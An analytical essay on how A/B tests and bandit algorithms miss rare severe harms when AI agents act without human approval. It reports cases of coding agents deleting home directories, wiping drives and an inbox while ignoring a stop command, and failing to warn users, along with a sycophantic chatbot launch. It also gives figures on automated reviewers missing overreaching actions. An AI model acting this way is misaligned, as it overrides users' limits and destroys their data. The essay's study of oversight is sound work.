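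The same thing happens with an ordinary guardrail. With 50,000 users per arm, a change that costs every user $1 has an 11% chance of showing no significant loss in one try and a 46% chance of doing so at least once in five tries. A non-inferiority test is more reliable, but repeated tries weaken it too. A loss equal to the margin has a 5% chance of passing in one try and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

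This can happen even when teams act honestly. They retest because they believe they have fixed the problem, and sometimes they have. But the company should consider the earlier results alongside the new ones. If one archive is lost in the first test and none in the second, the combined result is one failure among 100,000 treated users, which is what a change that harms one in 100,000 would produce on average.

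### The advice to run more and smaller tests

Every additional test is another chance to launch a change that does undetected harm. Yet Azevedo and colleagues, in their Bing study, recommend testing more ideas with fewer users each.

Their 2018 draft models a company with many ideas of unknown value and a limited number of users to test them on. The company divides its users among tests and launches every idea whose expected value is positive after the test. How it should divide them depends on how much better the best ideas are than the rest. If they are only somewhat better, a small test is nearly worthless because its noisy result is unlikely to change the company's decision, so a few large tests are best. If a handful of ideas are far better than the others, small tests are enough to find them, and the extra users in a large test only help the company find small gains.

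To see which case applied, they analysed about 1,505 Bing tests. They modelled the true effects with Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. The lower its degrees of freedom, the fatter the tails. Small tests are the better strategy when the degrees of freedom are below 3, and the estimate for Bing was between 1 and 2. At 1.5, effects ten times as large are only about 32 times as rare. They concluded that Bing's average test was larger than necessary and that testing more ideas would raise profits almost in proportion to the number tested. Bing could test 20% more ideas if it stopped screening them beforehand.

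These figures come from the draft. The published abstract of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives no estimate for the tails. It keeps the advice but omits "dramatically" from the draft's claim that simple changes at Bing could "dramatically increase" the productivity of innovation.

The fat tails in this study are differences between ideas, where one new feature may be worth more than a hundred others, rather than differences between users, where one person's loss outweighs thousands of small gains. The model assumes that a test's chance errors follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. The draft justifies this assumption by the millions of users in each arm and says that smaller samples may need a different model.

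Suppose the assistant's company can afford a million treated users, with as many controls, and divides them among different numbers of tests.

| Number of tests | Treated users in each | Chance of detecting a $10 everyday gain | Chance of detecting one severe failure per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 500,000 | nearly 100% | 38% |
| 20 | 50,000 | nearly 100% | 0.001% |
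| 2,000 | 500 | 89% | practically zero |

The advice to run many small tests is sound for finding large gains, because 2,000 small tests would find most of the $10 ideas among 2,000 candidates, while one large test can evaluate only one. But splitting one large test into even two smaller ones loses most of the power to detect the rare harm.

### How strongly would a company have to dislike losses?

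Netflix's data support a similar conclusion to Bing's. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) finds that if testing and launching cost nothing, Netflix should run many times more tests, make each one much smaller, and launch on weaker evidence. For one programme, the best threshold for a one-sided p-value was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulation, using the 0.05 threshold lost nearly 80% of the possible gains in some cases.

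They then ask what would justify the stricter threshold. One answer is cost, since 0.05 is about right if each launch costs as much as a year's work by several engineers. Another is risk aversion. They count a gain x as x, but a loss as

x + b·x, with b > 0

so that losses weigh more than gains. In their example, the 0.05 threshold is optimal when b is about 60. Few companies would say that they dislike losing a dollar 60 times as much as they like gaining one, so the usual threshold is already very cautious about ordinary losses.

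That caution doesn't extend to rare disasters. As with expected loss, a test without a severe failure makes a loss look practically impossible, so the estimated risk stays close to zero even when multiplied by 60.

### When one team's gain is another team's loss

Companies usually let product teams choose what to test and which metrics to track. A change can then pass because the harm appears in another team's metric. *Seesaw Experimentation* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2024) models a company that launches whatever improves the metric it currently prioritizes, without measuring the effect on another metric.

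Suppose a company measures one metric but not another, and ideas lose an average of $1 on each, with a standard deviation of $1. Suppose also that the two effects are unrelated. The company launches the roughly 16% of ideas that improve the measured metric, which gain 53 cents on it on average. These launches still lose an average of $1 on the unmeasured metric, so the company loses an average of 47 cents per launch even though every test shows a gain.

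The paper's remedy is a hurdle that requires a change to improve the measured metric by more than the harm the company expects elsewhere, here $1. Only about 2% of ideas pass, but they gain $1.37 on average, for a net gain of 37 cents. The main attraction for a company with thousands of tests is that departments don't need to meet. The problem is less common when gains have fat tails, as at Bing, because very large gains can outweigh more of the undetected harm.

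The results are theoretical, although experts at a large Chinese platform told Li and his co-authors that companies rarely track harm across products systematically. For the assistant, a $5 hurdle would stop a change that gains $2, but the company would first have to know the $5 cost. The paper suggests estimating such costs from past tests, which could work for harm to another team's sales but not for a disaster that those tests were too small to contain.

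The way companies reward teams can add to the harm. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes Amazon teams that test features on a part of the site whose overall quality another team is responsible for. Each launch adds upkeep and possible interactions with other features, but the team that made the change doesn't have to deal with them. If Amazon also credits teams with the raw estimates from their tests, it rewards them for errors that happen to be in their favor. In Kessler's model, teams rewarded this way run too many imprecise tests of unambitious ideas, and cheaper testing, including through AI, strengthens this tendency.

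Correcting the estimates for the winner's curse before giving credit removes the reward for noise. One part of Amazon's site switched to this method in 2024. Kessler compares the five months before the switch with the five months after and finds about 15% fewer tests, standard errors more than 30% smaller and less than half as many launches, yet he estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable. The launch criteria changed at the same time, so he can't attribute these changes to the scoring alone, but another part of the site that kept using uncorrected estimates showed no such shift.

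Halving the number of launches halves the accumulated harm if each launch carries the same hidden risk. The harm may fall by less than half, however, because the new scoring encourages bolder ideas, such as letting an assistant act without approval, and these may carry more hidden risk per launch.

### Comparing all the launches with a holdout

A company can measure the total harm from many launches with a holdout, a group of users from whom it withholds the launched changes for a long time. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes such groups as common in online experimentation.

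Suppose a company keeps 50,000 users on the original assistant as a holdout and compares them with 50,000 users who have all twenty changes. In two weeks, the second group has an average of ten severe failures and the holdout has none. Six failures against none are enough for a statistically significant result on the exact test, so the company detects the combined rise about 93% of the time, even though groups of this size are too small to detect the rise from any one change. If the company compares the holdout with all its other users, a holdout of 20,000 is enough.

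The 93% chance of detection depends on complete records and equal exposure. If only a tenth of the failures reach the data, the average number recorded falls to one and the chance of detection to about 1 in 1,700. If the users with the changes had them for only half of the two weeks, the chance is 38%. If the company can't tell the assistant's failures from the accidents that make one user in 1,000 lose an important file anyway, it will be comparing about 60 losses with 50, and its chance of a significant result will be roughly one in six.

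A holdout also detects harm late. If the company launches one change every two weeks and keeps counting failures, the 50,000 users with the changes will have had, on average, 10.5 failures between them after twelve weeks. By then, the company's 10 million users will have had about 2,100.

A holdout is also expensive. If the twenty changes were harmless, the holdout would forgo $40 per person every two weeks, or $2 million in all. Engineers would also have to keep an old version running and secure. In a product that connects people, other users are affected too, because a feature that both people must have can't work between a holdout member and a colleague outside the holdout. With a tenth of users in the holdout, everyone else would be unable to use the feature with about a tenth of their contacts. That also dilutes the measured effect unless the analyst corrects for it.

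As in any long test, the result applies to a mixture of versions, since the product may have one new feature in January and twenty in December. Even a clear result doesn't identify which launch caused the harm. One change might have caused all ten failures, or each of the twenty might have caused half a failure on average. The company could give every user a random half of the changes and compare people with and without each one, but detecting one extra failure per 100,000 would then take about 16 million users per arm. Examining the ten lost archives to find out what the assistant was doing is much easier, provided the logs exist.

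### A shared budget for harm

A company could limit the total harm in advance instead of waiting to measure it with a holdout. It would decide how much severe harm the year's launches may add together, deduct an amount from that limit for each launch, and stop approving risky changes when nothing was left.

It is hard to decide what to deduct from the budget. Suppose the budget is four severe failures per million users every two weeks. If the company deducts only harm that a test has detected, it deducts nothing for the twenty changes, and the budget never runs out. If it deducts the upper limit from the rule of three, a single test with 50,000 treated users and no failures uses up 60 per million, fifteen times the whole budget. Dividing the budget equally gives each of the twenty changes 0.2 per million, and showing that one change stays within its share takes 15 million treated users without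 a failure.

So the company would have to base the deductions on something other than the A/B test, such as how many irreversible actions a change allows without approval and how often similar actions have gone wrong. It could then check the total against its holdout and its incident records, and freeze new permissions if the total was too high.

A fixed budget can also block a valuable change because trivial ones have already used it up. Putting a price on expected severe failures avoids that. A team would subtract 50 cents per user from a change's corrected gain for every severe failure it expects per million users, and launch the change only if the result is positive. This is the hurdle from *Seesaw Experimentation*, set separately for each change.

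It is unclear whether any company keeps such a budget. Under their launch rules, Spotify and Airbnb judge each change separately. Amazon comes a little closer, since the team responsible for a part of the site sets the launch criteria for everyone who tests there, but Kessler doesn't describe a running total of harm.

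## Do A/B tests in practice favour autonomous features?

A test that misses rare losses doesn't necessarily favour autonomy. If asking for approval never prevented a disaster, a company would be right to stop asking. The claim that A/B tests select for dangerous autonomous features depends on four premises, and evidence can support or weaken each of them.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
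|---|---|---|
| Dropping approval brings frequent gains that a test records within weeks | Tests or field data that show more finished work soon after the change | Users who undo the agent's work, refuse it or leave |
| The severe losses are too rare, late or poorly recorded to affect the result | Reports of large losses that no test metric registered | Tests in which such losses do lower the metrics |
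| People would have stopped those losses if the agent had asked | Reviewers who refuse dangerous actions | Reviewers who approve them |
| The company launches when the test looks good | Launches that went ahead over other warnings | Launches that other evidence stopped, despite good results |

The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the third.

### Gains that appear within days

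Asking users for fewer approvals spares them many interruptions, which are easy to count. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks the user before it does anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI agent answers these requests instead. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. The second agent approved 713 of them and refused seven, and Codex had to stop and ask the user in only three cases.

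Such savings can show up in the metrics within days. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent live against an older bot that followed fixed procedures, with about 17,500 conversations in each arm. In eight days, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators' time per customer fell by 30%. Fewer customers got in touch again within 48 hours, so the agent doesn't seem to have closed conversations without helping people.

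The system's automatic metrics didn't include serious mistakes. Experts looked for them by reading a separate sample of 722 conversation segments and found critical errors in 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. This agent could misinform a customer, but it couldn't delete anything because its tools only read records, which limited the damage it could do.

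Coding agents also seem to raise output quickly. Schulz, writing for the code editor Cursor, describes a University of Chicago study in which companies merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) after Cursor's agent became the default. According to LeadDev, that figure comes from comparing 24 organizations with eight similar ones, and the study found no significant rise in changes that developers soon reversed. With only eight organizations for comparison, that is weak evidence that reversals didn't increase. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), another study of Cursor without random assignment, links adoption to faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. A two-week test would measure only the faster work.

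Autonomy doesn't always improve the metrics, though. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes agents that chose which messages to send to an app's users, first with guidance from human marketers and then alone. Engagement stayed above the control group's in both phases, but the gain shrank by about 15% once the agents worked alone. Because the autonomous phase came second, some of the decline may come from novelty wearing off.

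A/B tests are also good at catching agents that are often slightly wrong. Suppose the file-editing assistant, when it acts without asking, puts files in the wrong place for one user in five, and each of those users loses $15 worth of time. The average cost is $3 per user, which turns the everyday gain of $2 into a loss of $1. With 50,000 users in each arm, the test would find a significant loss about 89% of the time. Users who get tired of cleaning up may also leave, which would lower usage in the treatment arm.

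If agents that make many small mistakes also make more of the severe ones, an A/B test that blocks versions that make many small mistakes also removes some dangerous ones. This is a serious reason to doubt that A/B testing favours dangerous autonomy. But it depends on the two kinds of mistake being correlated, and some of the worst recorded failures came from slips that ordinary work would rarely expose.

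### Agents that destroyed their users' files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents and the files they can reach. The agent did confirmed harm in 158 of them. The rest describe attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which "~" also stands for on the command line. Another got the quotation marks wrong in a command and wiped an entire drive. A third destroyed irreplaceable personal documents in the user's iCloud storage. An agent could tidy thousands of ordinary folders without encountering a file named "~", so its everyday record would not reveal the risk of the first failure.

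Users permanently lost files in 40% of the cases where the reports make clear whether the files could be recovered, and more than half of those losses were total. The agent usually gave no warning. In 68% of the reports that describe its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Telling an agent to ask before acting may not help if only the agent's own judgment enforces the instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

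These cases show that losses can be large, but they can't establish a failure rate because nobody knows how many times the agents ran without trouble or how many victims didn't report their losses. Assuming 1.6 million users, 158 reported incidents would mean about one incident per 10,000 users if every victim had reported the loss, but about one per 100 users if only 1% of victims had.

The reports are some evidence against the idea that losses surface late. Of those that include when the user found out, 83% involved harm the user noticed immediately. But people can't report a loss they haven't noticed, so the sample probably contains too few late discoveries. The 8% of cases in which the victim never knew came from security researchers.

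### Do people stop a dangerous action when asked?

In the worked example, users catch every disastrous deletion if the assistant shows them a list first. Real users probably catch far fewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

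Most actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The AI reviewer in Codex also approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. The useful figure is how often people refuse actions they should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode missed only six of the commands that testers had refused, so requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943.

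The testers had none of their own files at stake, and people guarding their own work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to launch. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside comment on these figures, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep themselves safe. He also points out that auto mode let through the other 11%.

People did better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Another group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mainly because they told the agent to ask and then said yes. (Some of that group joined later, without random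 assignment.)

Attentive reviewers can also miss an error that looks plausible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used an agent that works through a web browser. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were also often highly confident while missing defects in an agent's programming work. A reviewer could just as easily miss a signed contract named "draft" in a list of 300 files.

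Users seem to give more thought to decisions that come up less often. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that whether users approve by habit depends on what they are asked to approve and how often, though it doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

In the worked example, dropping approval pays off once users let through more than 60% of the disastrous deletions. Anthropic's testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, severe failures already cost users in the control group an average of $4.32 each, compared with $5 without any check. Replacing their approval with an automated reviewer that stops 89% of the deletions would cut the average loss to 55 cents. The table still uses $2 for the everyday gain from not asking, though people who approve without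 reading have less time to save.

| Control arm | Treatment arm | True effect per user | Estimate if no severe failure happens in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval | No check | −$3.00 | +$2 |
| Approval by habit | No check | +$1.32 | +$2 |
| Careful approval | Automated reviewer | +$1.45 | +$2 |
| Approval by habit | Automated reviewer | +$5.77 | +$2 |

If neither arm has a severe failure, the test gives the same result for all four changes. That result overstates the benefit of autonomy in the first three rows and understates it in the last, because the test also misses disasters caused by actions that people approved. Missing rare losses therefore favours autonomy only when the old version was safer.

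The commands Anthropic's testers saw were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones are harder for auto mode's reviewer too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than its user wanted. In these misses, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic says that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

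### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned real users to an agent with or without approval steps and reported how often each version did severe harm. The closest experiments measure other outcomes. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), for example, compares privacy concerns and trust when a messaging agent always needs approval, never needs it, or asks only about sensitive information. In Yan's simulation, no action could harm anybody.

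Anthropic's data on harm in real use favour auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged some sessions for review in May and June 2026, and an AI model graded how much damage the agent did in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

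Those percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the comparison also depends on how often each mode's sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto-mode ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often than auto-mode ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

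People also choose their own mode. Someone about to change a production database may switch to manual approval because the job is risky, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in. Comparing sessions with and without approval therefore partly compares new users with experienced ones.

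The reported gains have the same problem. Anthropic says that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but keen and productive developers may have adopted it first.

### When good results outweighed the testers' doubts

The fourth premise concerns what companies do with their results, and OpenAI has described one case in unusual detail. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

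OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. The company first tested the model on fixed sets of questions, with generally good results. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

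OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch, and several said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no evaluation in its launch process that measured sycophancy. It launched the model despite the testers' doubts because the signals from users were positive.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On 28 April, it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

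The A/B test was a poor check on this particular fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also rewarded in training by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A more flattering model would therefore do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect measurements or people's impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy.

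This is good evidence that a company can let an A/B test override a warning, but it isn't evidence about rare failures or autonomous actions. The model gave sycophantic answers in conversation and took no actions in the outside world, and the behaviour was common enough for the company to recognize within days. The test failed because nobody had included the right metric. If the share of sycophantic answers had doubled from 5% to 10%, and there had been a reliable way to recognize them, about 440 independently rated answers per arm would have been enough to detect the rise with 80% power. Detecting the assistant's severe failures would take 790,000 users per arm, even with a perfect metric.

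### Launches that didn't rest on an A/B test

Developers have cited evidence beyond usage and satisfaction for recent changes that dropped approval steps. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested it with planted commands and hired outside specialists to attack it. OpenAI similarly tested its AI reviewer before using it internally. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's traffic contains too few dangerous situations, so they invented more. The reviewer refused about 90% of the invented actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. Stoianov and colleagues also required that experts find critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they reviewed, however much operator time the agent saved.

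These examples suggest that companies don't base launches on A/B tests alone, but they come from companies that chose to publish their methods and may not be typical. The developers also had a reason to consider more than productivity figures, because they knew that their agents could do harm. Anthropic's internal incident log includes deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared server) and attempted changes to a production database.

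A company can also stop a launch after a single incident, without waiting for statistical significance. This rule would not stop the assistant's launch in the 61% of tests without a severe failure. After a full launch, the assistant would destroy about seven archives a day, and the company would probably discover the problem quickly if the victims complained.

Suppose about five days then passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If all 10 million users were exposed throughout, the assistant would destroy about 36 archives, worth $18 million in total, while its everyday gains would be about $7 million. A quick rollback would keep the loss far below that of a permanent launch, but it couldn't restore the archives.

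## Can bandit algorithms avoid rare catastrophes?

An ordinary A/B test keeps the same split of users between two versions until it ends. A bandit algorithm changes the split during the test, giving more users the version that looks better so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best and trying the others.

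Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it would have earned by giving every user the best version, minus the reward it did earn. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) says good algorithms keep the regret after n users to the order of √n, or even log n, so the average regret per user shrinks towards zero. A company worried about harmful launches might hope such an algorithm would withdraw a bad version before many people received it.

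### Moving users before the first loss

Thompson sampling is a popular bandit algorithm. As *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes it, the algorithm starts with a prior and updates it as results come in. For each new user, it takes these steps:

1. Draw a random value for each version's average reward from the current posterior.
2. Give the user the version with the higher draw.
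3. Observe the outcome and update the posterior for that version.

Each version therefore goes to a share of users equal to its probability of being the better one, given the data and the model.

Suppose the assistant's company uses Thompson sampling with a flat prior and assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50. Users arrive in groups of 10,000, and the company sees one group's results before assigning the next. It splits the first group evenly, with 5,000 users in each arm. The autonomous version typically appears $2 better, with a standard error of $1. The algorithm calculates a 98% chance that the autonomous version is better, so it assigns about 98% of the next group to that version. There is a 95% chance that nobody has lost an archive by then.

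As long as no severe failure occurs, a bandit algorithm gives the autonomous version to about 94,000 of the first 100,000 users, compared with 50,000 in an ordinary test. The added exposure raises the chance of at least one severe failure from 39% to 61%.

The algorithm does respond once a failure happens. Suppose the 50,000th autonomous user loses an archive. The estimated effect falls to −$8, and an algorithm that still assumes a standard deviation of $50 moves practically everyone back to the approval version. This is an advantage over a company that launches after a good test and stops comparing. But if the algorithm re-estimates the standard deviation from the data, the standard error rises to $10, and about 21% of new users still get the autonomous version.

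If the owner doesn't discover the loss for months, the algorithm keeps giving people the autonomous version until then. The algorithm can also wrongly favor approval after an unlucky early failure. An autonomous version that fails for one user in a million is worth $1.50 more per user than approval, but there is a 22% chance that it fails at least once among its first 250,000 users, early enough for one loss to make it look worse than approval.

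### Measuring risk instead of the average

Risk-averse bandits replace the average with a measure that also reflects how bad the bad outcomes are. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) uses the mean-variance

MV = σ² − ρμ

where μ is a version's average reward, σ² is its variance and ρ sets how much risk the company tolerates. The algorithm looks for the version with the lowest value.

Another measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes. With α at 1%, it is the average outcome of the unluckiest 1% of users. In symbols,

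CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the outcome that a share u of users fall below. The table compares the measures for the assistant, taking the average everyday outcome with approval as zero.

| | Approval | Autonomy, true value | Autonomy, typical sample without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $0 | −$3 | +$2 |
| Variance | 2,500 | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| CVaR at 1% | −$133 | −$631 | −$131 |

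CVaR and mean-variance both rank approval first when computed from the true values. But 61% of samples with 50,000 autonomous users contain no loss, and CVaR ranks autonomy first in about nine out of ten of those. The variances in these samples also differ only by chance, so the $2 gain decides the mean-variance ranking.

When one loss occurs, it falls among the 500 worst outcomes and adds $1,000 to their average loss. CVaR then ranks the versions correctly, but so does the ordinary average, which has fallen to −$8.

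A risk measure changes the company's preference. The version that fails for one user in a million has a CVaR of about −$181, so a company using this measure would choose approval over it, even though the version is better on average. The company may want that, since the victims can't share in other users' gains. Mean-variance is harder to defend because, apart from the effect on the average, it penalizes a one-in-100,000 chance of gaining $500,000 as heavily as the same chance of losing it.

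*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of Thompson sampling for CVaR when outcomes have known limits, and tests it on synthetic data and a simulated farming problem. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) proves a broader result covering CVaR, mean-variance and many other risk measures. As the number of users n grows, the algorithm's regret grows like log n, with the smallest multiplier any consistently good algorithm can achieve.

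For each version, the method keeps every outcome so far and gives those outcomes random weights that add up to one. It then calculates the risk measure from the weighted outcomes and chooses the version with the best score. The random weights represent uncertainty and can make an observed loss count for more or less, but they can't give any weight to a loss that nobody has suffered yet, such as the loss of an archive if no autonomous user has lost one.

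Chang's proof also requires outcomes to vary smoothly, without a positive probability of any exact value, and to have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. A loss of exactly $500,000 breaks the smoothness condition. Spreading the losses over a range of amounts would formally satisfy that condition, but a guarantee about very large n still wouldn't protect the first 50,000 users.

An inequality in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) shows how sensitive CVaR is to a missing event:

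error in CVaR ≤ (U/α) × largest gap between the estimated and true distributions

Here U is the upper limit on the size of an outcome, and the gap is the difference in the shares of outcomes below each possible value. For the assistant, U is $500,000 and α is 1%, so a gap of one in 100,000 allows an error of $500, which is almost exactly the error in a sample without a severe failure.

An algorithm can also be risk-averse about its own uncertainty by giving more weight to the less favourable possibilities in its posterior. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this approach with a setting α that approaches 1 as caution increases (here α is not the worst share of outcomes). Its upper bound on regret, measured by ordinary average reward, grows roughly like e^(1/(1−α)), a factor of about 485 million at α = 0.95. Actual regret may be far smaller, but at extremely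 cautious settings the bound guarantees the company almost nothing useful about average performance.

### Treating the loss as noise

Heavy-tailed bandits keep the average as their goal but estimate it in a way that a few extreme values can't upset. Many of them build on the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. As *Fast UCB-type algorithms for stochastic bandits* (2024) describes the ordinary rule, the algorithm estimates each version's average from the k users who have had it and adds a margin for uncertainty,

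√(2v·log(1/δ)/k)

where v measures the noise and δ is the allowed chance of error. It then chooses the version with the highest total. Since the margin is larger for versions with fewer users, the rule explores what it knows least about. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that this optimism relies on later gains making up for early mistakes.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) replaces the ordinary average in this rule with more robust estimates. One is the truncated mean, which ignores values beyond a threshold. In the form given by *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026), when the variance is finite, the estimate counts the outcome X of the s-th user of a version only if

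|X| ≤ √(v·s / log(T^γ))

and otherwise counts it as zero. Here v is a known limit on the average squared outcome, T is the total number of users, and γ is a constant that sets how strict the rule is.

The threshold rises with s, so the estimate should eventually include even very large values, but for the assistant this takes a long time. With v at its true value of about 2.5 million, T at 10 million and γ at 2, the threshold is about $62,000 for the 50,000th autonomous user and doesn't reach $500,000 until about 3.2 million people have had the autonomous version. By then, an average of 32 of them have lost an archive, and the estimate never includes those losses. Ordinary capping would at least have counted each one as a loss of the capped amount.

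The median of means divides the users into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. If the company divides its 50,000 autonomous users into ten groups, one lost archive lowers one group's average by $100 and hardly moves the median. Each group would need roughly 69,000 users, or 690,000 altogether, for about half the groups to contain a loss.

Like capping, these methods protect against faulty records. Their confidence intervals also account for large losses that the estimates leave out, by staying wide while such losses remain possible. But UCB adds the width of the interval to the estimate, so greater uncertainty about disasters makes the algorithm more likely to choose the autonomous version.

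### Staying above a baseline

Wu and colleagues describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their conservative bandit guarantees, with high probability, that total expected reward never falls below a fixed share of what the existing version would have earned:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t, for every t

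Here μ(s) is the expected reward of the version given to user s, μ₀ is the expected reward of the existing version, and α is the share the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the budget for exploration.

A simple way to meet this condition is to use only the existing version until the budget can cover the worst regret likely to follow. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, mixes saving and exploring, which only adds a fixed term to the regret. For each user, it takes these steps:

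1. Find the version with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Calculate how low the budget could fall if this user got that version, using the lower ends of the confidence intervals.
3. Choose that version if the budget would stay at zero or above. Otherwise, choose the existing version, which adds to the budget.

Suppose the assistant with approval is worth $20 per user on average, and the company sets α at 10%. The required average is then $18, so each user of that version adds $2 to the budget. The autonomous version is actually worth $17 per user, so a correct calculation would deduct $1 for each of its users. But until the first loss, the autonomous version appears to be worth $22.

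With a 5% error rate and a standard deviation of $50, about 4,100 users of the approval version build up all the budget the algorithm needs. Once about 9,500 users have received the autonomous version, the lower end of its confidence interval passes $18, and the algorithm no longer needs a budget to continue. There is a 91% chance that nobody has lost an archive by that point. The guarantee fails because it assumes the noise has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with a known spread.

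Even if the guarantee held, it would allow disasters. If the approval version were worth $40, the required average would be $36, and the autonomous version's true value would be $37. The company could give the autonomous version to all 10 million users and destroy about 100 archives every two weeks without breaking the rule.

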